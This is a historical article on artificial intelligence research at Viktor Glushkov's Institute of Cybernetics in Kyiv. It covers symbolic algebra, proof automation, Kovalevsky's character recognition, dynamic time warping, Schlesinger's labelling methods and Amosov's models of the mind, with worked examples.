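# Artificial intelligence research at Viktor Glushkov's Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv

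## The institute and Glushkov's own plan for thinking machines

The Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv belonged to the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and was one of the largest centres of computing in the Soviet Union. It began in 1957 as a Computing Center and became the Institute of Cybernetics in 1962. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov directed it until he died in January 1982. By the end of the 1960s, its designs accounted for 30 percent of all Soviet-made computers, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine*. Its staff also worked on problems now classed as artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagreed about how to solve them. Glushkov wanted to automate reasoning. Vladimir Kovalevsky looked for the likeliest explanation of an image, the surgeon Nikolai Amosov tried to model the whole mind, and Alexey Ivakhnenko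 wanted to use the data to choose the model.

They called their field cybernetics. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced it in a 1948 book as "the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine", as quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action, compares that with its goal and corrects itself, as a thermostat does, or a body when it sweats. The Soviet press was hostile to such ideas at first. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) recounts that in May 1950 the science editor of the *Literary Gazette* mocked the American enthusiasm for computers. Within a decade attitudes had reversed, and cybernetics became a broad label for computing, automation and much else. CIA analysts noted that Soviet AI research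 was done under this label and listed pattern recognition, machine learning, problem solving and brain modelling among its topics.

Pattern recognition means assigning an image, a sound or another signal to a class, such as a letter or a word. This is difficult because no two typed or spoken A's are quite alike. A program therefore needs some rule for deciding which differences matter and which to ignore.

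The best-known learning machine of the period was the perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It built on a mathematical model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described in 1943 (Council of Europe, *History of Artificial Intelligence*). A simple perceptron takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, such as the brightness of points in an image, multiplies each by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the products. If the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold, the machine outputs "yes, this is an A", and otherwise "no". It learns the weights from examples. After a wrong "no" it raises the weights on active inputs, and after a wrong "yes" it lowers them. The errors eventually stop if some set of weights can separate the two classes.

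### From laboratory to institute

*Memoires of Victor Glushkov* gives the fullest account of how the institute arose and what Glushkov, its director, wanted from it. He dictated it in hospital, in entries dated from 3 to 10 January 1982. The foreword to the English edition places the recordings in his final nine days. That cannot be right, because he died on 30 January, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Victor Mikhaylovich Glushkov*, which reprints an obituary by the computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek.

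Glushkov's memoir is good evidence of what he intended and in what order. It is also fairly good evidence of failures, since he had little reason to invent them. It is much weaker evidence of who did something first, because he often calls his institute the first in the world at something, and weaker still on the motives of people he fought with. It may also leave people out, since it never mentions Ivakhnenko.

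Two of Glushkov's opponents, Boris Gnedenko and Kateryna Shkabara, wrote that he had contributed nothing to the "Kyiv", an early computer whose development he nominally headed. Glushkov called this "generally correct", credited the engineer Dashevsky, and added that Gnedenko and Shkabara had contributed nothing either.

Independent checks are scarce. The standard history, *Історія обчислювальної техніки в особах* (Malinovsky, 1995), is by a colleague of Glushkov's who designed one of the institute's computers and first published parts of the memoir. Outside observers confirm Glushkov's standing but give little evidence of which ideas were his. Holland (1967), writing in *Soviet Cybernetics* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that monitored Soviet computing, ranked him among the world's leading cyberneticists. Holland (1972), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, called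 him "perhaps the most powerful figure in Soviet computing".

In 1955 the government decided to set up computing centres in the academies of several Soviet republics. In Ukraine the task fell to Gnedenko, who directed the academy's Institute of Mathematics. He took over the laboratory where Sergei Lebedev had built MESM, one of the first computers in continental Europe. Lebedev's best engineers had already left for Moscow. Glushkov recalled that at most 40 people remained, four of them with the degree of candidate of sciences (roughly a PhD) and none with the higher Soviet doctorate. Gnedenko recruited Glushkov to lead them. Glushkov was a 32-year-old algebraist who had just defended his doctorate in Moscow and ran a small department at a forestry institute in the Urals.

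Glushkov came to the laboratory in 1956, and on 15 December 1957 it became the Computing Center, with about 120 employees. Zgurovsky (2023), in *Academician Glushkov's Legacy*, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine date the founding to 1957. The IEEE obituary gives 1956, perhaps because the decree had called for the new centres by then. The building had room for 400 people, on the assumption that it would only ever house a calculation service. Glushkov had larger plans and was already recruiting people in other cities, including Kovalevsky.

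Glushkov had early on set out to get rid of Shkabara, one of the four candidates of science whom Lebedev had left behind. She moved to the Institute of Mathematics and helped form a department of biological cybernetics there around Amosov. Gnedenko, meanwhile, was losing a fight with his own deputies. He and Shkabara began campaigning for a separate Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, arguing that Glushkov's center was only a computing center, and the newspaper *Vecherniy Kyiv* took up the cause. Glushkov believed that they meant to take his qualified people for the new institute and leave him running a calculating station. He replied that an institute of cybernetics already existed and that the academy could strengthen it. The Ukrainian party's science department and the academy's party committee sided with him. In February 1962, the Computing Center became the Institute of Cybernetics at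 its own suggestion. Gnedenko left for Moscow, and Amosov's department passed to Glushkov.

This account comes from the winner of the quarrel. The obituary and the encyclopedia both confirm the 1962 change but don't mention the quarrel. National politics probably helped too. At its 1961 congress, the Soviet Communist Party decided to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy in management, as the CIA (1966) reported. After that, there was good reason to include the word "cybernetics" in the name of a large computing center.

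### Reasoning first

Glushkov described and ranked the parts of his AI programme in the entry for 9 January 1982. He put the automation of mathematical reasoning first, starting with algebra and then moving to proofs. The senses came second, especially sight, because people take in most of their information through their eyes. Movement came third, in the form of a robot hand. Work on the meaning of sentences ran alongside. He expected the work on the hand and sight to come together in a robot, and the work on reasoning and language in a machine that people could talk to.

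Glushkov justified this order by saying that the main task was communication with a machine in natural language, which required automating logical reasoning first. He also thought reasoning was the easiest part, because logicians had already built formal systems that researchers could start from, while nobody had written down how people see.

He then partly retracted this, writing that when his group analysed the existing formal systems, they found them unsuitable for automation. He did not explain why in the memoir, but the usual difficulty is that classical logic was designed to show what a proof is, and a fully formal proof spells out every tiny step. There are also so many possible next steps that a program trying them blindly is unlikely to find a proof. Glushkov's answer was to build what he called a "practical mathematical logic", closer to the way mathematicians argue, first as software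 and later in the circuits of a machine. This weakens his case for tackling reasoning before vision, since the existing formalisms were what had made reasoning look like the easy place to start. It does not refute his case, because even an unsuitable formalism gave his group more to work from than they had for vision.

The plan also rested on a rule Glushkov applied to all research, the unity of long-range and short-range goals. Researchers were to take up a small job, however useful, only if they could see what it would lead to, and a long-term project only if it could be divided into stages that each had scientific and practical value, even if the next stage failed. A theorem-proving machine was decades away, so the work towards it had to produce useful results along the way.

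MIR-2 was a small computer for engineers and scientists that could do algebra with symbols. It could take a formula and return its integral as another formula, whereas an ordinary integration program takes numbers and returns a number. To integrate 2x·cos(x²), for example, a symbolic program has to find the substitution u = x², which turns the problem into the integral of cos(u), and then return sin(x²). According to Glushkov, MIR-2 found such substitutions by itself, including difficult ones, and solved integrals that some mathematics lecturers could not. Users wrote their problems in a language called ANALYTIC, which Zemanek's obituary describes as similar to the American algebra language FORMAC but much more comprehensive. In 1972, Holland listed ANALYTIC among the new Soviet developments, as a language for non-numerical dialogue between people and machines.

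MIR-2 also reflected Glushkov's view of how hardware should be designed. The usual design, which goes back to John von Neumann, keeps the machine's own instructions as simple as possible and relies on software to translate everything else into them. Glushkov thought this made sense only while each digit of an arithmetic unit needed at least one vacuum tube. He expected circuits to become cheap, and he wanted the machine's built-in language to be close to the one its users wrote in. By his account, everybody criticised this idea sharply, including Lebedev. The MIR computers followed it anyway, and in 1969 Glushkov's team received a USSR State Prize for MIR-1, the earlier model.

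Glushkov called MIR-2 "still a primitive artificial intelligence", because the rules of algebra are older than cybernetics and people do not ordinarily regard applying them mechanically as thought. His judgement seems fair. Choosing a substitution does involve some search, which is also central to theorem proving, but the program can work out from an integral what kind of answer to look for, while a theorem often gives much less guidance. MIR-2 did succeed on its own terms as a product, as the rule required.

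Work on proofs went more slowly. The programme dates from about 1970 and is known as Evidence Algorithm, although Glushkov did not use that name in his memoir. It aimed to build a machine that could follow a mathematician's argument at a mathematician's pace. The user writes a proof in a formal language that resembles ordinary mathematical prose, leaving out the steps that a trained reader would supply. For each step, the machine tries to fill in what was left out, and if it succeeds, the step counts as evident. With a better prover, more steps count as evident, so people can write shorter proofs.

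In 1982 Glushkov said that work on the new logic was going well and that a machine for automating proofs was still "in prospect". He did not live to see one, but researchers in Kyiv and Paris later built a software checker along these lines, the System for Automated Deduction, with an input language called ForTheL. A descendant, Naproche, comes with the proof assistant Isabelle and checks mathematical texts that people can read as English.

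Glushkov wanted machines to reason about much more than textbook mathematics. His institute was automating laboratory experiments, and he wanted to add deduction so that computers would set up an experiment, process its results, test the existing theory against them and, if necessary, develop a new theory. They would do this in dialogue with people at first, and later independently.

### Sentences, perceptrons and a hand

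The language work produced an early result and then stopped. Around 1962 Glushkov devised algorithms for judging whether a Russian sentence makes sense, and his former student A. A. Stogniy programmed them. From a stream of sentences, the program built a network of which words go together, which would now be called a semantic network. The program could reject a grammatically correct sentence such as "The chair stands on the ceiling" because it conflicted with the rudimentary picture of the world in the network. The group also found an efficient way of coding the network, which was important on a computer of that time.

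Glushkov presented the work in Munich in 1962 at the congress of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. He recalled that it caused a sensation among the Americans, who had nothing like it, and that it got him elected to the federation's programme committee. The second claim fits poorly with Zemanek's obituary of him, which lists him on the programme committees for the 1968 and 1974 congresses, and as chairman in 1971, but mentions no earlier post. Zemanek's list may be incomplete, or Glushkov may have confused two memories. His is also the only account of the sensation. He gave no figures for how many sentences the program handled or how often it judged them correctly, so it is impossible to tell how far it went beyond well-chosen examples.

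The end of the project is easier to establish because Glushkov spoke frankly about it. Stogniy left for another subject. Glushkov moved A. A. Letichevsky, who had worked on the program part-time, to the automation of proofs, and had no time to continue the algorithmic work himself. He said the program should have led to machine translation, but he lacked the people and the area "withered away". By his own rule the project failed, because its promising first stage was not followed by a second. Moving Letichevsky, whom he had hired in 1956 against Gnedenko's wishes, also shows that Glushkov acted on his ranking when he had to choose between language and proof.

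Learning machines had a smaller place in his work. In 1962 he published papers on the mathematical theory of how perceptrons learn, and he counted a book on self-organising systems (the period's term for machines that improve their own behaviour) among the works that led to his election to the Ukrainian academy in 1961. But perceptrons do not appear in the memoir, and learning from examples was not one of the lines of research in his AI programme. He was probably interested in the perceptron as a mathematical object, a kind of automaton whose behaviour he could analyse, rather than as a route to intelligence.

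The robot hand made less progress than the sentence program. In 1959 Glushkov set the task of building an automatic hand on a cart that would move along the control panel of any installation, flip switches, turn knobs and read the instruments. Its simplified vision only had to make out the divisions on a scale. The design was sensible, since reading a dial is far easier than seeing in general, but Glushkov had no one who liked working with mechanics. He eventually gave the job "by exclusion" to Parkhomenko, the head of the operations department, who needed some scientific work and could do nothing else. Parkhomenko did not succeed. In 1982 the arm was still a bottleneck, although by then V. Rybak, Glushkov's deputy on the academy's robot council, was producing good mechanical parts for large defence enterprises, and the institute was making the control system for him.

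Glushkov thought that with good workshops he could have had a mechanical hand by 1963 and been the first in the world. It is doubtful that he would have been first, because Heinrich Ernst had a mechanical hand with touch sensors working under computer control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1961.

### A director who tried not to interfere

Glushkov blamed most of these disappointments on a shortage of the right people, and his way of managing made him unusually dependent on them. Under what he called decentralised responsibility, he gave each area to one person, judged that person by overall results, and otherwise did not interfere, "even if I see that they are doing everything wrong". His example was housing, which he had delegated to his deputy V. S. Mikhalevich. When employees complained about a decision, Glushkov refused to review it. He reasoned that Mikhalevich had spent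 an hour and a half on the question, and that a director who overturned such decisions after a five-minute conversation would soon have no one willing to make them. If he saw a pattern of mistakes, he would talk to Mikhalevich about the general style of work, not the particular case.

Glushkov was much less restrained about what people should work on. When T. P. Marjanovich, who had six staff, received eight separate orders for computer simulations and asked how he could fill them, Glushkov told him to drop several and write a general simulation language instead. Glushkov then persuaded the customers to accept it. He intervened similarly in vision research. He found Kovalevsky, arranged his transfer from Kharkiv and decided that the first product should be a machine for reading typed characters.

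In the interview *Vera Glushkova*, his daughter recalled that he opened a department at the institute as soon as he heard of a new direction. The robot hand shows the limits of this approach. Glushkov could create a post and set a task, but once he had put the wrong person in charge, his own rule kept him from stepping in to do the work. The rule also makes credit harder to assign, because a director who declines on principle to correct his department heads may house a method for twenty years without believing in it. His influence on the other groups is therefore easier to trace in the people he hired, the problems he set and the products he asked for than in the methods the groups used.

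Another weakness, he admitted, was that the arrangement worked with two levels of management but broke down with three, because deputies such as Mikhalevich and Stogniy could not bring themselves to delegate to their own subordinates. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine reports that by the mid-1980s the institute had more than 2,000 staff in 52 departments.

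## Kovalevsky's view: find the likeliest explanation of an image

Glushkov's own part is clearest in machine vision. The institute did not have "a single person who could work on this", he said, so he brought in Kovalevsky from Kharkiv and organised the work on image recognition. He said he hired people less for their specialty than for their enthusiasm, potential and ability to work in a team. In 1962 he also published a description of a scanner for testing recognition programs, with Kovalevsky and V. I. Rybak. The theory seems to have been Kovalevsky's, since he was the sole author of the 1962 paper on its central technique, *The correlation method for image recognition*.

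### A typed digit as a damaged copy

Kovalevsky began with how an image is produced. A typewriter has one ideal 4, and every 4 on the page is an imperfect copy of it. Eliseev and Kovalevsky (1962), in *Investigation of an Algorithm for Recognising Typewritten Characters*, allowed for copies that sit slightly to one side, look darker all over or have a different contrast, and for noise that makes single points lighter or darker. Recognising the digit means finding the ideal character and the distortions that together best explain what the scanner measured.

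If the ideal character has brightness eᵢ at point i, the model of the image at a given shift is

xᵢ = a·eᵢ + b + noise,

where a is the contrast and b the change in overall brightness. If the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread at every point, the likeliest explanation is the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. With the best a and b for each candidate, that means choosing the ideal character that correlates most strongly with the image.

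To train the program, an experimenter scanned only one good specimen of each digit. The program recorded the specimen at 8 × 16 points, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the 128 numbers so that their squares added up to 1. These numbers became the reference for that digit. To read an unknown digit, the program multiplied its brightness values by the corresponding numbers in each reference, added up the products, and repeated this at every allowed shift. It then chose the digit whose reference gave the highest total.

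Subtracting the average keeps the score the same when every point of an image darkens by the same amount. For example, if a reference has four points with the values ½, ½, −½ and −½, an image with brightness 10, 10, 2, 2 scores 8, and so does a darker copy with 8, 8, 0, 0. A change of contrast multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same reference still scores highest.

A perceptron also computes a weighted sum of brightness values, but it learns its weights by correcting them after each mistake, so it needs examples of a 4 in the various positions where it may appear. Kovalevsky took the weights from a single specimen and built the shifts in position into the program.

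He later gave a general reason for working this way. In *Image Pattern Recognition* (Russian 1977, English 1980), he wrote that nobody can build "a universal machine which can learn an arbitrary classification". The preface does not name the perceptron, but the remark applies to the grander hopes people had for it. A black-and-white image of 128 points can take 2¹²⁸ forms, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. The examples alone don't determine how to classify the rest, so every learning machine relies on some assumption.

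A perceptron also relies on an assumption, that a weighted sum can separate the classes. The book's survey of the field distinguishes methods that make assumptions about the family of decision rules from methods that make assumptions about the signals. Kovalevsky preferred the latter. This was a good choice for typed characters, because anyone can check how a typewriter spoils a letter. Describing how a face or a street produces an image is much harder. Kovalevsky conceded that, except perhaps with printed characters, published systems still made far more errors than people did. He did not reject adjustable weights altogether. One chapter describes a gradient method for computing a reading machine's templates, which adjusts them step by step to reduce an upper bound on the probability of error.

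### Thirty-five thousand digits

Eliseev and Kovalevsky tested the correlation method on the "Kyiv" computer. Their scanner moved a spot of light over the paper and measured the reflection in 16 levels, at up to 256 × 256 positions. They first compared the ten reference digits with one another. The pair most easily confused was 4 and 1, because a 4 scored 80 percent as high against the reference 1 as against its own reference. Misalignment therefore must not lower a digit's score against the right reference by more than a fifth. They worked out from the way scores fell as a digit moved that the shifts had to be smaller than 0.83 of the distance between neighbouring points, and they chose half that distance between points. Trying the resulting 100 positions took about two and a half minutes per digit.

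For the main test, a typist produced 35,000 digits in random order on five kinds of paper, each with three carbon copies. The program misread two digits, neither of them on a top copy, and gave no answer for three others, which were so pale that the scanner registered only white paper.

Reading all 35,000 digits would have taken the program about two months of continuous computing, so Eliseev and Kovalevsky looked through them by eye and ran it only on the several hundred they could not be sure of. The error rate of roughly 1 in 17,500 therefore depends partly on their judgement that the program would have read the clearer digits correctly. That is plausible, given how far apart the references were, but the test covered only ten characters from one make of typewriter.

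### Letters that touch

When the letters in a line of text run together, the program has to recognise them to know where to cut, but recognising them depends on where it cuts. Kovalevsky did both at once by finding the sequence of letters that best explains the whole line. He used dynamic programming, a technique that solves small subproblems once and reuses their answers. The American mathematician Richard Bellman had developed it in the 1950s.

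Divide the line into narrow columns, and let F(k) be the best score for any reading of the first k columns. The last letter in that reading has some width w, and the columns before it must themselves have the best possible reading. Therefore

F(k) = max over letters c and widths w of [F(k − w) + match of c with the last w columns],

with F(0) = 0. If the match scores are logarithms of probabilities, adding them multiplies the probabilities, and the highest total belongs to the likeliest line.

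Take an invented strip of five columns and an alphabet of r (two columns wide), n (three) and m (five), with these match scores:

| Columns | Letter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | r | 4 |
| 1–3 | n | 5 |
| 1–5 | m | 8 |
| 3–4 | r | 1 |
| 3–5 | n | 5 |
| 4–5 | r | 1 |

No letter is one column wide, so there is no reading of the first column alone. Then F(2) = 4, from r, and F(3) = 5, from n. F(4) = F(2) + 1 = 5, from two r's. For the whole strip there are three candidates for the last letter:

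- r gives F(3) + 1 = 6
- n gives F(2) + 5 = 9
- m gives F(0) + 8 = 8

So F(5) = 9 and the last letter is n. The letter before it, found by going back to F(2), is r, so the strip reads "rn". A program that worked from left to right and took the best match each time would have started with m, because 8 is more than 5 or 4. The m would have used up the whole strip, for a score of only 8.

A line of 60 characters from an alphabet of 40 has 40⁶⁰ possible readings, even if the cuts between characters are known. If the line is 600 columns wide and a character can have five possible widths, the recursion needs only about 600 × 40 × 5 = 120,000 match scores.

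Kovalevsky also proved exactly when a machine can output the first letters of a line before processing the rest. Every reading must have a cut somewhere within any stretch as long as the widest letter. If the best readings up to each possible cut in that stretch all begin with the same letters, the rest of the line cannot change those letters.

He extended the method to shapes built from elementary pieces according to rules, including handwritten characters. For these shapes, the method produces both a label and a description of how the pieces fit together. According to the book, his methods were also used to process photographs of particle tracks from physics experiments.

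### The reading machine

The institute built the reader for typed letters and numbers that Glushkov had wanted as a first product. He recalled that it made "a small series of 5 or 8 units". The machine worked, but it was expensive and could hardly compete with punched cards, so mass production would not have been profitable. It was worth using only where the information already existed as typed reports and transferring it to cards was impossible or inefficient.

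Glushkov gave no speed or error rate for these machines. The last chapter of Kovalevsky's book covers a reader called CARS, perhaps the same machine or a related one, and describes tests on a large number of documents. The failure Glushkov described was commercial, since even a machine with excellent recognition could lose to people punching cards if their labour cost less.

### From typed lines to speech

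Glushkov said that Kovalevsky developed applications to speech "independently" of him, and that Taras Vintsyuk took the work on. Vintsyuk, an engineer born in 1939, had studied at the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. The references in Vintsyuk (1968), *Speech discrimination by dynamic programming*, show the link with the work on the typed line. They include Kovalevsky's correlation method and a 1965 paper by another Kyiv researcher, Mikhail Schlesinger, on recognising sequences of patterns.

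Two recordings of a word rarely line up, because a speaker may drag out one vowel and clip the next. Stretching the whole recording evenly does not help. Vintsyuk's method, now known as dynamic time warping, finds the best uneven stretching. Let the recordings be sequences a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₘ, and let d(i, j) be the difference between aᵢ and bⱼ. In its usual modern form, the lowest cost D(i, j) of matching the first i items of one with the first j of the other is

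D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)],

starting from D(1, 1) = d(1, 1). The first two options let an item in one sequence match several in the other, and the third moves both sequences forward. Neither can run backwards.

In a real recogniser each item is a set of measurements of a short slice of sound, but single numbers are enough to show the method. Matching 1, 2, 3 (down the side) with 1, 1, 2, 3 (along the top) gives these costs:

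| | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom right-hand corner holds the answer, which is zero because the single 1 stretches to cover both 1s and the other numbers match exactly. For the reversed sequence 3, 2, 1, the answer would be 5. To recognise a word, the program compares it with a stored specimen of each word in the vocabulary and picks the word whose specimen gives the lowest number.

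Too much freedom to stretch can make different words look alike. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, limited how steeply the matching path could rise or fall, which improved discrimination between words. By 1980 the approach had "found widespread use" in recognising isolated words, according to Myers, Rabiner and Rosenberg (1980), in *Performance Tradeoffs in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Isolated Word Recognition*. In their abstract, they credit recent variations to Sakoe and Chiba and to an American group, and do not mention Vintsyuk. Vintsyuk's paper came before Sakoe and Chiba's first congress paper on the subject, from 1971, but this does not show that it influenced them, and they may well have found the method independently.

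### Schlesinger: learning without labels, and whole images

In his book, Kovalevsky thanked Schlesinger "most warmly" for many discussions, and Schlesinger also worked on some of its themes. One was learning from unlabelled examples, which the Kyiv group called self-learning. Given a model of how each class produces its signals, a program can make an initial guess about the classes, assign the examples to them, re-estimate the classes from those assignments, and repeat.

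Suppose the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 are to be split into two classes, with starting guesses of 1 and 2 for the centres. The first round assigns only the 1 to the first class, so the centres become 1 and 7. In the second round the 2 moves to the first class, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5. The statistical version gives each example a probability of belonging to each class instead of assigning it wholly to one. In 1968 Schlesinger published a paper on the connection between learning and self-learning, and researchers in Prague later cited it as an early source for this procedure. Most statisticians know the procedure as expectation–maximisation, the name it received in an American paper of 1977.

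Schlesinger's other problem was how to extend the method for typed lines to whole images. The task is to give every point t in an image a label xₜ, such as "ink" or "paper", so as to maximise

Σ gₜ(xₜ) + Σ gₜₜ′(xₜ, xₜ′).

The first sum measures how well each label fits the brightness at its point, and the second measures how compatible the labels of neighbouring points are. Dynamic programming works along a line because the best way to continue depends only on the last cut. But in an image 100 points high, the boundary between the finished part and the rest contains 100 points, and with two possible labels for each point, the program would have to store the best score for 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

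The fullest account of Schlesinger's solution is *A Linear Programming Approach to Max-sum Problem*, by the Czech computer scientist Tomáš Werner (2005). Werner traces the solution to a 1976 paper that generalised an idea from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, critics of the perceptron. They had studied properties of an image that a machine can check patch by patch. Schlesinger used such local rules to define a class of ideal images, and then asked which of them was nearest to a given noisy image.

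His method starts with an upper bound on the score of any consistent labelling. The bound is the sum of the best label score for every point and the best label-pair score for every pair of neighbours, with each choice made separately even if the choices contradict each other. The method then moves score between points and pairs in ways that lower the bound without changing the total for any complete labelling. If the separate best choices eventually agree, they form the best labelling.

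Suppose two neighbouring points can each be labelled A or B. The first point scores 2 for A, the second scores 2 for B, the pair scores 3 if the labels are equal, and everything else scores 0. The bound is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, but the best labellings, AA and BB, score only 5. If the points' scores are moved into the pair, the pair scores 5 for AA, 4 for AB, 0 for BA and 5 for BB, and the bound drops to 5. In an image each point belongs to several pairs, so its score has to be divided among them. Finding the division that gives the lowest bound is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Even the lowest bound may be above the true maximum, as expected for a problem that is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case efficiently).

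The Kyiv group also developed two practical algorithms for lowering the bound, one by Kovalevsky and V. K. Koval in 1975 and one by Koval and Schlesinger in 1976. Schlesinger pointed out that their stopping test did not guarantee the lowest bound, so both can stop too early.

Werner found that other researchers, including Martin Wainwright and colleagues in the United States, arrived at the same linear program between 1998 and 2002. *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*, by Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky, obtained the bound differently, by splitting the problem into tree-shaped ones that dynamic programming can solve. Boris Flach independently rediscovered Kovalevsky and Koval's algorithm in 1998. Werner thought the old work could still add to the newer research, because Kovalevsky and Koval's algorithm never raises the bound, whereas the message-passing algorithm of Wainwright's group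 can.

Werner goes further on a web page about these papers, titled *LP Relaxation Approach to MAP Inference in Markov Random Fields*. He says that Schlesinger developed the basics of image analysis with Markov random fields (probability models in which each point depends directly only on its neighbours) before such fields were known. That overstates it a little, because statisticians were already writing about them by 1974, though their widespread use in image analysis came later. Kovalevsky and Koval never published their 1975 algorithm, but computer-vision papers such as *MPLP++* (2020) now cite it as an unpublished work from the Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics.

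## Amosov's view: build a model of the whole mind

Nikolai Amosov wanted to model a person's whole mind, which nobody could describe as exactly as Kovalevsky could describe how a typewriter distorts a letter. He was a heart surgeon with a second degree in engineering, and he ran a heart clinic and a biocybernetics department at the same time. Biocybernetics treats living things, including their brains, as systems that process information and control themselves.

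This department moved to Glushkov's institute from the Institute of Mathematics, where Shkabara had set it up. Glushkov disliked her but credited her with finding Amosov.

Glushkov had been helping Amosov even before the move. The Institute of Mathematics had no workshops, so Glushkov's staff built Amosov a heart-lung machine, which pumps and oxygenates a patient's blood while the surgeon works on the heart. Glushkov remembered it as the first such machine used in heart operations in the Soviet Union, but he was probably wrong, since Alexander Vishnevsky had already operated with one in Moscow in 1957. Later the institute made artificial heart valves for Amosov and put up a building for his laboratory, but this generous support did not include ideas about the mind.

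### Why model a whole person

In 1964 Amosov formulated his hypothesis about how the brain processes information, and he published it as a book in 1965. The English translation, *Modeling of thinking and the mind*, came out in New York in 1967. According to a history of the department, reposted as *TAIR Autonomous Robot*, the book was the "bible" of the department's researchers for a couple of decades. Its main idea was to simulate the brain of a human being as a member of society, rather than memory, perception or learning separately.

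Amosov explained his approach to general readers in a 1968 booklet, *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modelling Complex Systems"). He divided any complex living system into three parts, which handle knowledge of the outside world, action, and the needs of the body. The third part produces feelings, which affect the other two. An animal sees everything, he wrote, but mainly recognises what worries or interests it most. On this view, a model of perception is incomplete without motives.

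Kovalevsky's program could read a 4 without having motives, so not every recognition task requires them. They are more plausibly needed in a crowded scene, where an animal has to pick out the few things that matter to it.

Amosov added that in people, long training during upbringing can strengthen socially useful responses until they overpower instinct, and can instil new feelings, such as duty. He also thought the brain's material was not essential. A system's program could in principle survive if other physical processes replaced the ones that carried it out.

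### How the network works

The department later called Amosov's models M-networks. Each node stands for something whole, such as a wolf, hunger or running away. Amosov thought that in the brain, a structure of many nerve cells would do the work of one node, so he objected when people called his models neural networks.

The nodes form levels, which Amosov called floors. In one of his examples, the active receptors a, b, d and f on the first floor excite nodes A and B on the second. These excite a single node, α, on the third, which represents the whole image. The match need only be approximate, so many similar images can excite the same node.

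Other nodes recognise sequences. When a familiar sequence begins, its node can become active before the rest has happened, which is how Amosov explained foresight. Links grow stronger with use and weaken without it. A combination that recurs often enough gets its own node on the level above.

A single scene excites many nodes at once, including nodes for its parts, for the whole and for qualities such as loudness or speed. Amosov saw that this would produce chaos unless strong nodes inhibited weak ones. For animals with a cerebral cortex, he proposed a central mechanism, the "system of amplification and inhibition", which at each moment strengthens the most active node and damps all the others. He identified this with attention and called it the first stage of consciousness.

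The numbers in this example are invented. A sheep sees grass nearby and a wolf in the distance. Its eyes add 5 to the grass node and 4 to the wolf node. Hunger adds 4 to the grass node. The sight of the wolf also excites fear, which raises the wolf node's activity by half. The central mechanism then doubles the activity of the more active node and halves that of the other. The grass node excites grazing, and the wolf node excites running away.

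| Situation | Grass | Wolf | After amplification and inhibition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, wolf far away | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 | grass 18, wolf 3 | graze |
| Hungry, wolf close | 5 + 4 = 9 | 8 + 4 = 12 | grass 4.5, wolf 24 | run |
| Fed, wolf far away | 5 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | grass 2.5, wolf 12 | run |

Without the doubling and halving, the sheep in the first row would have an urge of 9 to graze and an urge of 6 to run, and might do a little of each. The first and last rows show the same scene and differ only in the sheep's hunger, which changes what it does.

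In Amosov's model, inhibited nodes still receive signals and collect information in case it becomes important. Otherwise the grazing sheep would never notice the wolf coming closer. He thought the subconscious was this kind of processing, not a region of the brain.

Human choice takes more steps. Different feelings suggest different actions, and a person first tries each one out in imagination. Memory records how pleasant and how unpleasant each outcome would be. The person also has models of other people, usually those close to them, and imagines how each action would make these people feel. Their expected pleasure or distress affects the person's own, which is how society influences the choice. The person then picks the action with the most pleasant and least unpleasant result.

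To compare the outcomes, the model needs a common scale for pleasure and displeasure. Amosov did not have one. He admitted that happiness would remain a vague notion until psychologists and physiologists had studied it properly.

### Setting the numbers by hand

Amosov's booklet includes a general procedure for building such a model. The builder first decides what the model is for and how detailed it has to be. Organs are detailed enough for a model of blood circulation, but a useful model of cancer has to start from molecules. The builder then draws the elements and their links, and gives each element a rule for how its output depends on its inputs. In modern notation, the activity of node i after a short interval Δt is

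xᵢ(t + Δt) = fᵢ(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t), u(t)),

where u stands for outside influences and fᵢ is the rule for that node. The builder holds u constant at first and looks for values at which all the nodes balance. After that, u can change, and a computer recalculates every node at each interval.

The rules should come from measurements, but hardly any existed. Amosov complained that biologists ran their experiments too loosely to supply them, and he expected the work to take decades. In the meantime he recommended "heuristic" models. Specialists would set the missing rules from experience, intuition and scattered data, then run the model, compare it with the real system and correct the rules.

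However, a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. Suppose an observer saw a very hungry sheep keep grazing beside a wolf. Raising the contribution of hunger from 4 to 8 would make the grass node score 13 against the wolf's 12, and the model would then fit the observation. This fit would be very weak evidence that sheep have such nodes.

Amosov defended heuristic models as "a modern form of hypothesis" that could suggest new experiments and save researchers from doing unnecessary ones. He also thought the usual alternative, a theory of the mind in words, was worse because it cannot be run and every reader imagines a different version of it. The builder of a working model has to state every link, and the model may behave in ways that none of its builders foresaw.

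These are good reasons to build such models, but the models still need to be tested on whether they predict behaviour that their builders did not use to set the numbers. Ivakhnenko, also at the institute, made a test of this kind part of his method for learning a network's structure from data. Amosov advised treating the results with caution while the rules remained approximate and the structure reflected the builder's own views.

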